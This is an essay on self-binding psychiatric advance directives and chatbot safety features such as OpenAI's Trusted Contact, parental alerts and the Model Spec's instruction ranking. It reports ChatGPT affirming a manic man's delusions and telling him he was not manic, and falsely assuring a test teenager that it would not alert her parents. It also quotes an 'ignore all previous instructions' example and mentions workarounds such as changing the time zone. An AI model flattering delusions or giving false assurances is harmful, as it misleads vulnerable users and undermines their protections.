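The drafting nearly went wrong. Jessica wrote a first version online with an independent facilitator, then discussed it with her consultant, the facilitator and a relative, who noticed that her mood was very low. She still had the basic capacity to make decisions about her care, but she had trouble imagining that she would recover or that different outcomes were possible. They postponed the meeting, and she became more depressed and needed support from a home treatment team. When they met again after her recovery, she could explain her wishes more fully, and she added a note to the document that her thinking was clearer.

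Jessica listed her signs of mania as spending lots of money, not sleeping, inviting random people into her life and having too much energy. She wrote that she needed to be in hospital if she became "psychotically manic". She named the drugs she was most likely to accept, warned against olanzapine, and refused electroconvulsive therapy. She said that if she later contradicted all this, staff should follow the plan, which she described as "me being my own mother". In August 2021, the team put the document in her electronic records with an alert for staff to read it in a crisis. They also sent copies to her GP, a London-wide database and trusted relatives.

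When Jessica relapsed, she at first stood by the document and was willing to plan her care with the staff. As the mania grew, she told them to disregard it and follow her present wishes, because she had written it while depressed. The woman in the opening example gives her AI assistant much the same reason for ignoring her instruction. Jessica's reason was partly true, and if she had lacked capacity when she wrote the document, it might have had no legal standing. But her own note recorded that the depression had lifted, her consultant had assessed her capacity at the time, and her description of herself when manic matched what staff were now seeing. The clinicians who had read the document don't seem to have found the decision very hard.

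At least 13 professionals dealt with Jessica on her way to compulsory admission, including crisis-line, emergency and ward staff, but only two referred to the document in planning her treatment. Both were psychiatrists from a team that included people working on the project. The document appears in the records of two meetings, the assessment at which professionals decided to detain her and a ward round where Jessica brought it up herself. In a hospital without such a project, perhaps nobody would have consulted it.

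Almost a year after her detention, Jessica had recovered and still wanted her earlier wishes to prevail. She was pleased that at least some staff had taken the document seriously. But she had found the assessment frightening, with so many people coming into her home. She asked staff to call the police only if necessary in future.

Her approval both before and after the episode is better evidence than either would be alone, since people who approve of compulsory treatment afterwards have rarely asked for it beforehand. But it comes from one person, whom the researchers chose because she relapsed during the study and was willing to tell her story. The researchers had also helped to run the project. With no comparison, nobody can know whether, without the document, clinicians would have detained her later or not at all.

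The wider claims for directives have the same weakness. A psychologist told van Melle and colleagues about a patient whose hospital stays could double in length if she waited for medication, and whose directive got her the medication quickly. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) announced that researchers from four institutions had found that the benefits of directives clearly outweigh the risks. The researchers relied on the literature and interviews, so their finding is an informed judgement rather than a measured effect. Scholten and colleagues cite good evidence that ordinary psychiatric advance directives reduce involuntary admissions, but this evidence doesn't extend to self-binding directives, which might work as intended and lead to more compulsory admissions, each earlier and shorter. A fair test would have to compare the length of episodes, the damage done during them, and how many patients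 were later glad of the treatment.

### The Dutch declaration

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with a law specifically for self-binding directives. It introduced the law in 2008 and replaced it in 2020 as part of a new act on compulsory care. Nauta and Meynen (2025) explain in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* that a judge can normally authorise compulsory care only if a mental disorder creates a risk of serious harm and nothing milder would remove that risk. In a directive, a patient can describe circumstances in which they should be treated before they reach that point. One of van Melle's patients said that without the directive nobody could have admitted them in time, because they never became dangerous enough.

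Under Dutch law, a patient can more easily use an advance directive to ensure she receives psychiatric treatment, even if she later refuses it, than to prevent treatment. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, doctors can override an advance refusal once the patient meets the ordinary criteria for compulsory care.

To use a directive, the public prosecutor has to bring the case before a judge, and the whole procedure takes over four weeks in some cases, according to Scholten and colleagues. For comparison, the health ministry's yearly statistics show that an ordinary first application for compulsory care took an average of 27.7 days to prepare in 2023, and that courts then took just under 13 days to decide on applications of all kinds (Ministerie van VWS, *Ketenmonitor Wvggz 2023*, 2024). Mania can develop within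 days. A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a patient whose authorisation should have taken three days but didn't arrive in time, even though everybody, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once.

If a patient deteriorates that fast, clinicians can use an emergency procedure in which the mayor authorises up to three days of compulsory care. Mayors did so 8,672 times in 2023. But the procedure requires an immediate threat of serious harm, which the patient wrote the directive to avoid. Berghmans and van der Zanden had already argued in *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) that too many detailed rules could undermine the power such directives were meant to give patients.

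Few people make a declaration, and courts rarely base decisions on one. The ministry's figures show 250 new declarations in 2023 and about three court decisions a month based on one, or some 36 a year out of 15,655 decisions on court-ordered care (roughly one in 430). An unused declaration is not necessarily a failure. Many of these people presumably stayed well, and others may have accepted treatment voluntarily when somebody reminded them of what they had written, which the policy expert in van Melle's study had seen happen.

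The interviews suggest why. Many professionals had never heard of the declaration, and one patient was shocked to learn how long it had existed. Some psychiatrists who knew of it told patients that it was a lot of work and didn't always help. Others thought many patients had too little insight into their illness to write one without considerable support. So enrolment fails partly because the professionals who would have to help expect enforcement to fail. They have some reason to, since one woman had asked for medication immediately on admission, but her outpatient team didn't tell the ward about the directive until a week later.

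Van Melle and colleagues favour a much faster procedure. The patient's psychiatrist and a trusted person chosen by the patient would apply together, and a judge would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours.

### Where advance consent has less force

England and Wales have no law supporting self-binding directives, as Stephenson and colleagues noted in their 2026 case report. Jessica's document relied on two existing laws. Under the Mental Capacity Act, she could state what care she wanted, including when she should be assessed for compulsory admission. The decision to detain her fell under the Mental Health Act, which requires two doctors and an approved mental health professional, often a social worker, to agree that detention is necessary and lawful. They should take her statement into account but don't have to follow it. An independent review of the Mental Health Act recommended that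 patients get help to write "advance choice documents" about their care if detained, and the government committed to this. Stephenson and colleagues expect many patients to want a self-binding clause in theirs.

In Germany, advance directives are binding for mental as well as physical illness. But doctors can treat a patient against her current wishes only if the ordinary criteria for involuntary treatment are met, so she can't use a directive to authorise such treatment earlier.

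In Australia, a valid directive can still fail. Del Villar and Ryan examined the law there as it stood in 2020 and concluded that consent given in advance is often not effective. A patient might sign the right form, lose capacity as expected and ask for a sensible treatment, yet still not receive it. One obstacle is that if she resists, somebody may have to restrain her. In the Australian Capital Territory, clinicians may not restrain her on the basis of a directive. In Queensland they may if she specifically authorised it. Elsewhere the law is unclear, so doctors who act on her earlier consent take a legal risk.

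A patient's later refusal may also cancel the directive. In most Australian jurisdictions that have legislated on the point, only a person with capacity can revoke a directive. In Western Australia, however, any change of mind revokes it, even an informal one by a person who has lost capacity. A directive meant to override a refusal the patient foresees is therefore nearly useless there, because the refusal revokes it.

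In several jurisdictions, doctors can set a directive aside if they think circumstances have changed. In Queensland and South Australia, they can also do so if it conflicts with good medical practice. These exceptions make sense for a patient who has developed a heart condition since she listed her drugs in the directive. But they also let a doctor who dislikes compulsory treatment, or is short of beds, find a reason not to act.

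| Place | When a directive can lead to treatment | What may stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | In the circumstances the patient described, if a judge agrees | A procedure slower than the relapse |
| England and Wales | When professionals decide to detain her under the ordinary law | Professionals who never see it or disagree |
| South Australia | At signs she chose herself, or on loss of capacity | The doctor's discretion |
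| Queensland | On loss of capacity, with restraint only if she authorised it | A doctor who finds it clinically inappropriate |
| Western Australia | On loss of capacity | Any change of mind |
| Australian Capital Territory | On loss of capacity, if a tribunal agrees | Any need for force |

### Safeguards

The usual proposal is to assess capacity twice, once when the patient writes the directive and again when clinicians want to use it. Dutch law requires an independent doctor to make the first assessment. According to the 2023 review, structured tools can make such judgements highly reliable. But Jessica would have passed a capacity assessment on the day of her first meeting, when she was too depressed to imagine getting better. The people who knew her postponed the meeting because they considered more than whether she would pass.

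The first assessment doesn't rule out pressure from others either. Relatives may want a quieter life, and clinicians a more compliant patient. A psychologist in the Dutch study described a woman with an intellectual disability whose partner did not have one. The partner and the professionals were supposed to monitor each other's influence on her.

Independent review means that the clinician who wants to treat the patient does not decide alone. This protects the patient against hasty or self-interested use of the directive, but each additional person involved adds delay. The Dutch procedure involves a prosecutor, an independent psychiatrist and a judge, and can take longer than the early stage of an episode lasts. The proposed 24-hour decision would still involve a judge but would shorten the wait.

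A time limit reduces the harm when everyone involved is mistaken. Dutch patients must state the longest period of compulsory treatment they will accept and the conditions under which it must end. This answers part of Strotz's worry about irrevocable commitments, because a patient who misjudged her future wishes is bound only for some weeks. But the limit can be too short. Chang and Huang's results suggest that a woman who allowed three weeks might go home still manic.

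After an episode, the patient and her clinicians can go over what happened and change the directive. The Dutch patient whose sister had phoned the clinic said she learned more each time she fell ill and could add which drugs she liked and disliked. Jessica replaced a contact who had died and described how she wanted assessments to go. Some of van Melle's interviewees doubted that such reviews happen often enough. A hospital that relies on an outdated directive may be enforcing wishes the patient gave up years ago. A review also lets the patient say that the treatment was worse than the episode and that she doesn't want it again.

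Most proposals let a patient revoke the directive while she has capacity, so that she can act on a change of mind. Hospital staff must then assess her before they accept a revocation, which stops her from cancelling the directive during a psychosis. The assessment wouldn't stop Mr A on his first sleepless night. If he still has the capacity to refuse medication, he probably also has the capacity to revoke the directive, and a week later the doctors would have no directive to follow. A waiting period before a revocation takes effect could prevent this, but like a month's delay on changing a phone limit, it would also bind a man who had soberly changed his mind.

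## ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

Since May 2026, OpenAI has let adults who use its chatbot ChatGPT name one person for the company to alert if they seem to be at risk of suicide. The feature, called Trusted Contact, is much milder than a psychiatric directive because it authorises no treatment and takes nothing away from the user. OpenAI only asks the contact to get in touch with the user, so no doctor or judge has to approve the arrangement.

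### From invitation to notice

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026), the user enters another adult's details in the settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and must accept it within a week for the feature to become active.

From then on, automated systems look for conversations in which the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger. When they flag one, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages her to get in touch with that person herself and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, text or in the app. The message gives only the general reason and includes nothing the user wrote. It asks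 the contact to check in and links to advice on how to do so. The user can remove the contact in the settings at any time.

The announcement mentions self-harm, but OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, mentions only suicide. Someone who injures herself without wanting to die can't tell from these pages whether her friend would hear about it.

OpenAI seems to have changed the feature little since its launch. By August, users could ask ChatGPT whether they had a contact set up. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) have no entry on the feature for late September or October. Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies the company's notes up to 2 December, has none for that period either.

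### Finding the setting

Rhitu Chatterjee, a reporter for the American broadcaster NPR, uses ChatGPT but had never seen any mention of Trusted Contact, and neither had her editor or several other users. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), published in September, a colleague who had never used the chatbot opened an account. The app asked her to pick a voice but did not mention the feature. When she asked about it aloud, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. It did not confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee insisted.

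OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact was not yet available in voice conversations, which may partly explain the wrong answer. That gap matters more as voice use grows. According to Releasebot, OpenAI reported in November that voice use had nearly doubled since July.

OpenAI also told NPR that when someone's messages suggest suicidal thoughts and serious distress, ChatGPT "may" tell them to set up a contact. That is late to start, because the user has to choose somebody, enter their details and wait for them to accept, which can take days. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, tried the steps and found them simple, but thought they might be harder to follow if she were very upset. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others.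 Someone who believes this may not want to name a friend, even if they are able to fill in the form.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency. The experiments with smokers and phone limits also suggest that more people enrol when someone visits or prompts them. Asking every new user for a contact would probably raise enrolment more than simplifying the form would. Some people would type in a name just to get past the page, as some gym members accepted contracts they had no use for. But the friend also has to accept, so both have a reason to think about it.

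Some evidence suggests that people want such a check. Whiteside's charity runs support groups for people who struggle with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. In focus groups earlier in 2026, members said it would help to name someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. They know from experience the state the check is meant for, whereas most of John's savers had no such experience with a savings contract. But the members had already joined a group and accepted help from other people, and Lockman expects more reluctance from those who have never told anyone. She added that a chatbot can't replace a trained clinician in working out with a patient who the contact should be.

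OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Its announcement and help pages contain no figures on uptake, false alarms, missed crises or what happened after a notice.

### The warning before the notice

Once a contact has accepted, whether OpenAI alerts them depends on what the user writes and then on a reviewer's judgement, not on whether she wants the check at that moment. ChatGPT tells her that the contact may hear from OpenAI but does not ask her permission.

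The signal covers only one kind of crisis. The woman in the opening example, who wants an investor pitch at three in the morning, might be in serious trouble without mentioning suicide. She also uses the assistant for work, and OpenAI does not offer Trusted Contact in its Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces.

If the user sees no warning, OpenAI does not send the conversation for human review under this feature or notify the contact. A user who chose her sister as her contact can therefore write about a bad week without wondering whether her sister already knows. If a warning does appear, she can call her sister first and explain in her own words, which is probably easier for both of them than an unexpected call.

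But the warning also gives her time to act against the check. She can stop typing, move to another chatbot or remove the contact. If she believes that she is a burden, she may want to keep her contact from worrying about her. OpenAI doesn't say in its help pages whether removing the contact during the review stops the notice.

Secret notices would avoid this problem, but users would soon learn about them and some would keep quiet. Suppose 100 people with a contact reach a crisis, and the systems and reviewers recognise everyone who writes about it. Without warnings, 20 say nothing for fear of a secret report, and OpenAI notifies 80 contacts. With warnings, all 100 speak openly. If 15 of them then remove their contact before a notice is sent, OpenAI notifies 85, which is more than it would without warnings. If 25 do, it notifies only 75. The people who keep quiet would be hard to count, but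 OpenAI could use its own records to count the removals that follow a warning, and so measure how often the check fails because users remove their contact during the crises it is meant for.

### One friend and one message

A notice protects the user only if the contact reads it and responds. OpenAI requires an email address for the contact but only recommends adding a phone number, and an email that arrives at night may go unread until morning. The company says that the feature is not an emergency service and that people should not rely on it alone.

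The contact also starts with very little information, because the notice leaves out what the user wrote. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises them to ask directly about suicide, and adds that research shows such questions do not increase suicidal thoughts. They should also offer to ring a helpline together, call the emergency services if the danger seems immediate, and try another trusted person if they can't reach the user. The advice is sensible, but it leaves an untrained friend to judge how urgent the situation is, even though a reviewer at OpenAI has just read the conversation. Leaving out the chat does protect the user's privacy, and many users would probably refuse to enrol otherwise.

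Each account can have only one contact. Suppose a friend has a 60 per cent chance of seeing a message within an hour. With two friends who check their phones independently, the chance that at least one sees it rises to 84 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). The real gain would be smaller, since most people sleep at the same time and each friend might assume the other had called. A second contact would also let one more person know about the crisis.

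### Alerts to parents

OpenAI built Trusted Contact on its earlier alerts to parents, which outsiders have tested. Since September 2025, a parent and a teenager have been able to link their ChatGPT accounts. Either can send the invitation, so a teenager can choose the check herself, though it will often be the parent's idea. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked. They cover serious self-harm concerns, signs of disordered eating, and cases where OpenAI has closed the teenager's account over conversations about violence. Trained reviewers check the first two kinds before OpenAI sends an alert.

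The American non-profit Common Sense Media tested the alerts between July and September 2026 for its report *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers created more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. They posed as teenagers and wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

OpenAI explained afterwards that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. It told Tech Times UK (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026) that it uses this time to check the parent's identity, to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult or to somebody dangerous. Once the accounts are linked, it has committed to sending alerts in under an hour. The delay explains only some of the missing alerts, because Common Sense Media found that some of its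 test accounts had been linked for longer than three hours. Common Sense Media did not say how many, so the size of the failure is uncertain.

In longer tests that lasted weeks, four alerts did arrive. Two came on an account where testers sent 990 prompts before OpenAI launched its teen mode in August, one of them three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after. The other two came on a different account, where testers sent 450 prompts after the launch, and both arrived within an hour of testing on the topic. The low ratio of alerts to prompts overstates the problem, since nobody would want a separate alert for every message. It is more worrying that OpenAI sent no further alerts as the conversations about suicide and eating disorders went on.

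Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework might not trigger an alert the first time she mentions suicide. The results fit this conclusion, but there were only four alerts. The accounts also differed in other ways, since the new ones were on the free plan and the two alert emails that Common Sense Media published came from a paid account. In the organisation's other tests, some AI mental health apps made for teenagers did much better, with an explicit disclosure leading to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

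On one of the linked accounts, ChatGPT also told the tester that it wouldn't contact her parents, although alerts were on. An adult with a trusted contact gets a warning before anyone reviews her conversation, but a teenager in the tester's place would have got a false assurance. That assurance might encourage her to talk, but it could destroy her trust in the chatbot once an alert reached her parents.

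### Break reminders

ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after long use, which could in principle help with a state that never leads to talk of suicide, such as mania. Common Sense Media sent nearly 2,000 prompts from teen accounts and saw only two of these reminders. Both appeared in single conversations of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half. None appeared in three-hour sessions in which the testers spread almost 400 prompts over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, not the total time a person has spent. Someone in a manic state who opens a new chat for each new project might never see one.

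Quiet Hours, which block ChatGPT at set times, are firmer. A parent can set them on a linked account, and teenagers without a linked parent can set their own. On linked accounts, the testers found they could get around them only by changing the device's time zone.

### Leaving with or without notice

An adult can remove her trusted contact by selecting "Remove" in the settings and confirming. According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, the contact then gets a brief message that she has removed them. A teenager can unlink her account from her parent's just as easily, and OpenAI notifies the parent.

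| | Trusted Contact | Parental controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who the check is for | One adult user | A teenager linked to one parent or guardian |
| When it starts | When the contact accepts, within a week | When both have agreed, plus up to a few hours for alerts |
| How the user leaves | Removes the contact in the settings | Unlinks the accounts in the settings |
| What the other person learns | That they are no longer the contact | That the teenager has unlinked |
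| How the other person leaves | Asks OpenAI's support team, then waits up to a week | Unlinks in the settings |

Notifying a parent when a teenager unlinks her account gives her a little more reason to stay linked, because she can expect questions if she leaves. Even a small deterrent can hold someone to a plan if it is immediate. A teenager in despair may not care about the questions, but the notice still helps because it gives the parent a reason to ask how she is just when the alerts stop.

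The removal notice sent to a trusted contact is harder to interpret. OpenAI tells contacts that they may be removed for different reasons, such as being too young for the role. A user also has to remove and reinvite a contact just to correct a phone number, and she has no working contact until they accept. A friend who gets a removal notice may therefore assume it is routine. OpenAI recommends that users talk to their contact before adding them, and the two could agree then that the friend will call the user after any removal notice.

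Some ways around these safeguards alert no one. Since 30 October, OpenAI has let people stay signed in to two accounts in its phone apps and switch between them, and each account keeps its own settings. An adult could presumably continue the conversation in an account that has no contact, or open another company's chatbot. A teenager can also register a new account as an adult. Common Sense Media sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and ChatGPT never moved them into its teen mode, even when the testers said they were 13. When a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's turns 18, parental alerts end, and she has to set up a trusted contact herself if she wants something similar.

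### The case for letting people leave freely

A woman who named her husband as her Trusted Contact in March may be afraid of him by July. If she could not remove him at once, OpenAI might tell him that she was suicidal, which a violent man could use against her. Removing him also carries a risk, because he is notified that she has done it. Common Sense Media's testers posed as a 14-year-old with an abusive father and warned ChatGPT that contacting him would put her in danger. Her account could be linked to only one parent, so an alert would have gone to her father or to nobody.

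Contacts also need a way to leave, and theirs is slower than the user's. According to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, someone who has accepted must write to the support team and wait up to a week. Someone who declines an invitation can never receive another from the same user, so a brother who declines because he thinks the first message is a scam can't accept later.

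Being able to remove a contact freely probably also makes people more willing to name one. It may help them speak openly too, since a user who could not remove her mother as a contact might stop telling ChatGPT how she feels. OpenAI has published nothing that shows how large either effect is.

A waiting period like the ones on phone limits would stop some people from removing a contact in a crisis, but it would also leave the frightened wife exposed until it ended. If users could have a second contact, she could remove her husband immediately and keep her sister, without finding someone new and waiting for them to accept. A user in a suicidal crisis could still remove both contacts, but both would find out.

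## Proposed advance statements for chatbots and the instruction rules they would meet

OpenAI alerts a trusted contact only about suicide or self-harm. A user can't tell the company that her crises begin with sleepless nights and plans for a business empire. Two groups of researchers have proposed letting people tell a chatbot in advance how they become ill and how it should respond, much as Jessica told her hospital.

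### Two proposals

The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues made one of the proposals in *Delusions by design?*, a 2025 preprint that led to a 2026 article in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. They were responding to reports that chatbots had echoed or amplified delusions, particularly in people already vulnerable to psychosis. They suggested personalised instructions, regular check-ins, a digital advance statement and safeguards for escalation. The assistant would help someone distinguish what is real and notice a relapse, rather than act as a therapist or friend.

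A man who has twice come to believe that his neighbours were filming him could describe that belief, and the sleepless nights that came before it, in his instructions to the assistant. He could also allow the assistant to speak up if he starts asking about hidden cameras. At a check-in, it might ask how he has slept. In the advance statement, he would record what he wants to happen in a crisis, including when to bring in his brother.

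Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *The Agony of Opacity*, want chatbots to offer every user an optional advance directive. The chatbot would make the offer when someone first turns to it for mental health support or starts discussing philosophy. In several reported cases, people who had been using a chatbot for spreadsheets or screenplays moved on to philosophical questions and came to treat it as the final authority on their own lives. The user would describe how they behave when a crisis is coming and choose what help they want, such as reality checks or a nudge to talk to someone they trust. They would also name close companions whom the chatbot could suggest contacting. Pendse and colleagues would ask everybody because some people with no history of psychosis have reportedly developed it while using chatbots, and because a routine question carries less stigma.

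The timing is a weakness because someone's first long conversation about the nature of reality may come on his third night without sleep, when he feels better than ever and has no warning signs to report. Pendse and colleagues themselves cite research showing that distress makes it harder to take in and reflect on new information. It would be safer to ask people when they open an account and again after an episode, when they know more about their own warning signs.

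They also don't say where the directive would be kept. They suggest putting a user's preference about the chatbot's role as a supporter in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives with each conversation. They don't suggest this for the directive, although where it is stored matters far more than it would for a preference for gentle questions.

Neither paper tests its proposal. *Delusions by design?*, a perspective piece, calls for urgent trials designed with patients and clinicians. Pendse and colleagues call for interviews with people who use mental health services, and suggest two existing questionnaires to measure whether users feel more in control and find the extra steps acceptable. Those answers would help with enrolment. To find out whether a statement holds, researchers would have to follow people who wrote one into their next episode, and count how often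 the chatbot acted on it and how often the person cancelled it first.

### A manic man and his chatbot

A case report Morrin co-wrote gives some idea of the difficulties such a statement would face. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took about ten grams of dried magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He believed his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that somebody ought to study it. He also spent much of that time in long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o.

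When his partner and a friend brought him to hospital, he turned down the antipsychotic olanzapine, partly because of what ChatGPT had told him. He later gave the doctors the transcript. Some of the chatbot's advice was sensible. It told him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it mostly agreed with him. It told him that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment" and suggested ways to brand and promote his revelations. When he asked what mania was, it answered that mania usually comes with a loss of insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care.

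Shah and Morrin can't say whether ChatGPT made the man worse. They consider the drugs the more likely cause, and he had also barely slept. The transcript shows how one model behaved at one time. When he gave the same prompt to a different model, it suggested he speak to a doctor or another health professional.

The doctors found that he lacked the capacity to consent to admission and detained him. His family restricted his access to his laptop, and the ward wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Shah and Morrin acknowledge that this limited his right to receive information, but consider it justified because he lacked the capacity to make decisions about using the chatbot and the ban was temporary and under review. Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and had more insight. The restriction stayed in his plan when he went home, now with his consent. He later spent six weeks in a private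 hospital, where he stopped taking olanzapine. He had the capacity to refuse it by then, and he still recovered.

Shah and Morrin recommend that clinicians discuss a "digital safety care plan" with patients, which would restrict chatbot use during acute psychosis. They also suggest that services cover safe AI use when they plan for relapses. Ward staff can restrict a patient's devices, but at home someone else has to do so, or the chatbot has to behave differently.

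### What a plan would have had to do

This man would almost certainly not have written a statement before his episode. He had never been ill, and he had come to trust AI after several years of reliable help from it at home and at work. If ChatGPT had asked all its users for their warning signs, he would have had none to give. At best, it could have offered him a list of general signs, such as very little sleep combined with a sudden sense of genius. He could write a much better statement now, after an episode, though he may never need it if he stays off psychedelics.

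Detecting the episode should have been fairly easy once it was under way. He reported insomnia, planned to quit his job for a music career, and asked whether his insights could make him a billionaire. By the end he was asking why he was in hospital. But the model that received these messages was also telling him he wasn't manic. If the same model has to decide whether an advance statement applies, it can make the same mistake. A separate system that takes no part in the conversation would be less likely to do so.

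A statement could also make such a system much more accurate. Shah and Morrin cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of its users in a given week, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of these people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 630 who show these signs and about 10,000 who don't, so 94 per cent of its alarms would be false.

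Suppose OpenAI runs the same detector on 1,000 people who wrote a statement because of past manias, and who are ill for four weeks a year on average. In a typical week, 77 of them are ill. The detector flags 69 of these and nine of the others, so nearly nine in ten alarms are correct. The numbers are invented apart from OpenAI's estimate, but the difference should hold generally, because someone who writes a statement tells the provider that she is much more likely than most people to need it. She can also add signs of her own that a general detector would miss.

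Once the plan took effect, the chatbot would have had to stop developing the man's ideas and leave decisions about olanzapine to his doctors. The advice to sleep wasn't enough, since it came alongside the branding suggestions. The chatbot might also have reminded him of the warning he had written himself. He recalls ignoring his family, friends and doctors while he depended on the chatbot's replies, so he might have listened to the warning if it came from the one source he still trusted. He might instead have stopped trusting the chatbot and opened another app, and one case can't show which would have happened.

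And he would probably have cancelled the plan. "I believed I was thinking more clearly than ever", he wrote afterwards, and someone who believes that sees no reason to heed a warning from his earlier self.

### How OpenAI ranks instructions

Whether he could have cancelled it with a single message depends on the provider's rules. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the spec's core the Chain of Command, a framework for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict.

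The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by who gives them. Root rules come first, and only OpenAI can write them and nobody can override them. Next come system rules, which OpenAI can vary between products or groups of users, then instructions from developers, who build applications on the model, and then those from users. Guidelines come last, and even hints from the context can override them. Higher instructions override lower ones, and when two instructions of the same rank conflict, the one in the later message applies.

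OpenAI rewrote the document a year later. Its announcement of 29 October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes the new version as organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can alter. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document, so a model may behave better or worse than its rules.

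One of OpenAI's examples from 2025 looks a lot like a self-chosen check. A developer has set the model up as a maths tutor that gives a 14-year-old hints but never the full solution. The student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, because the developer outranks the student. If the student herself had asked for only hints and then changed her mind, the model should solve the problem.

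### One instruction and its countermand

Suppose the woman from the opening example adds a sentence to her midnight rule, telling ChatGPT not to believe her if she says the rule no longer applies. When she is manic, she says this in the same conversation, explains that she was low when she wrote the rule, and asks for her investor pitch.

Under the 2025 rules, the model first collects every instruction that might be relevant. Both of her instructions are, and both have a user's rank. It then discards any that conflict with a higher rule. This step removes neither, because OpenAI doesn't prohibit investor pitches at any hour. Next it discards any instruction that a later message of the same rank contradicts. This removes her rule about business ideas, along with the sentence that was supposed to protect it.

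Under the rules, the model should also ignore an instruction that it suspects is a mistake, and ask for confirmation before it does anything with serious consequences. But OpenAI is thinking of slips, such as a forgotten "not" or a malicious sentence that the user pasted in without reading. The model may also push back politely if a request seems to go against the user's interests, as long as it respects her final decision. ChatGPT would therefore most likely mention the old rule, perhaps ask whether she is sure, and write the pitch, which makes the rule about as strong as an iPhone app limit with an "Ignore Limit" button.

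A model that pays attention to intent might still handle her last sentence better. People often give instructions about how to treat their later ones. A student may ask for a quiz and tell the chatbot not to reveal the answers even if she begs, and a chatbot that gives in at the first plea has misunderstood her. The woman's sentence has the same form, but the student can end the quiz at any time by saying she is tired of it, and nobody minds if the chatbot takes her at her word. With the woman's protective rule, the chatbot would have to tell a real change of mind from the one she predicted, and she might express both in the same words.

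The 2026 version deals with regret more directly. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond if she thought more carefully, and gives the example of someone who regrets an angry email. The model can raise such concerns, but it shouldn't treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision she has already made, because a model that privately decides what people really want takes the choice away from them.

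That is a good argument against a chatbot that guesses, but it is weaker here because the woman had already decided in writing about this exact situation. The chatbot would be choosing between two of her own decisions, and the ranking favors the later one. Perhaps OpenAI would defend this as the least presumptuous choice, and for most instructions it is. But it guarantees that a statement meant to outlast a change of mind will fail when she changes her mind.

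The new version also gives the model more reason to stop and ask. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the model should disclose its assumptions or check with the user when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. Asking works there because the user can look up the right account. But if the model asks the woman at three in the morning whether to go ahead, she will say yes, because she is then in the state she wrote her rule to guard against.

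Permission to contact somebody has the same difficulty. The 2025 version forbids the model to message other people on its own initiative to solve a user's problem, but allows actions the user has agreed to in advance. A user could therefore authorise it to write to her sister after three nights of heavy use. Any such agreement must have an end date, after which the model has to stop until she confirms a new one. She can also change the agreement herself, so she can withdraw the permission on the third night.

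Mowshowitz contrasts the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. A model trained Anthropic's way presumably has more freedom to judge which of the two instructions reflects what the woman cares about, so it might refuse the pitch where a strict ranking would allow it. But its decision would be harder to predict, and someone who depends on an advance statement in a crisis would like to know beforehand that the model will follow it.

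### Where to keep the statement

The maths tutor case suggests a way round the problem. If the provider ranked her statement above her messages, the model would keep to it for the same reason that it keeps to the developer's instructions. It would do so even if she explained that she wrote the statement while low, because OpenAI tells its models not to be drawn into arguments about how higher-ranking instructions apply. Whether a statement can withstand her later messages therefore depends mostly on how the company builds the product, particularly where it stores the statement.

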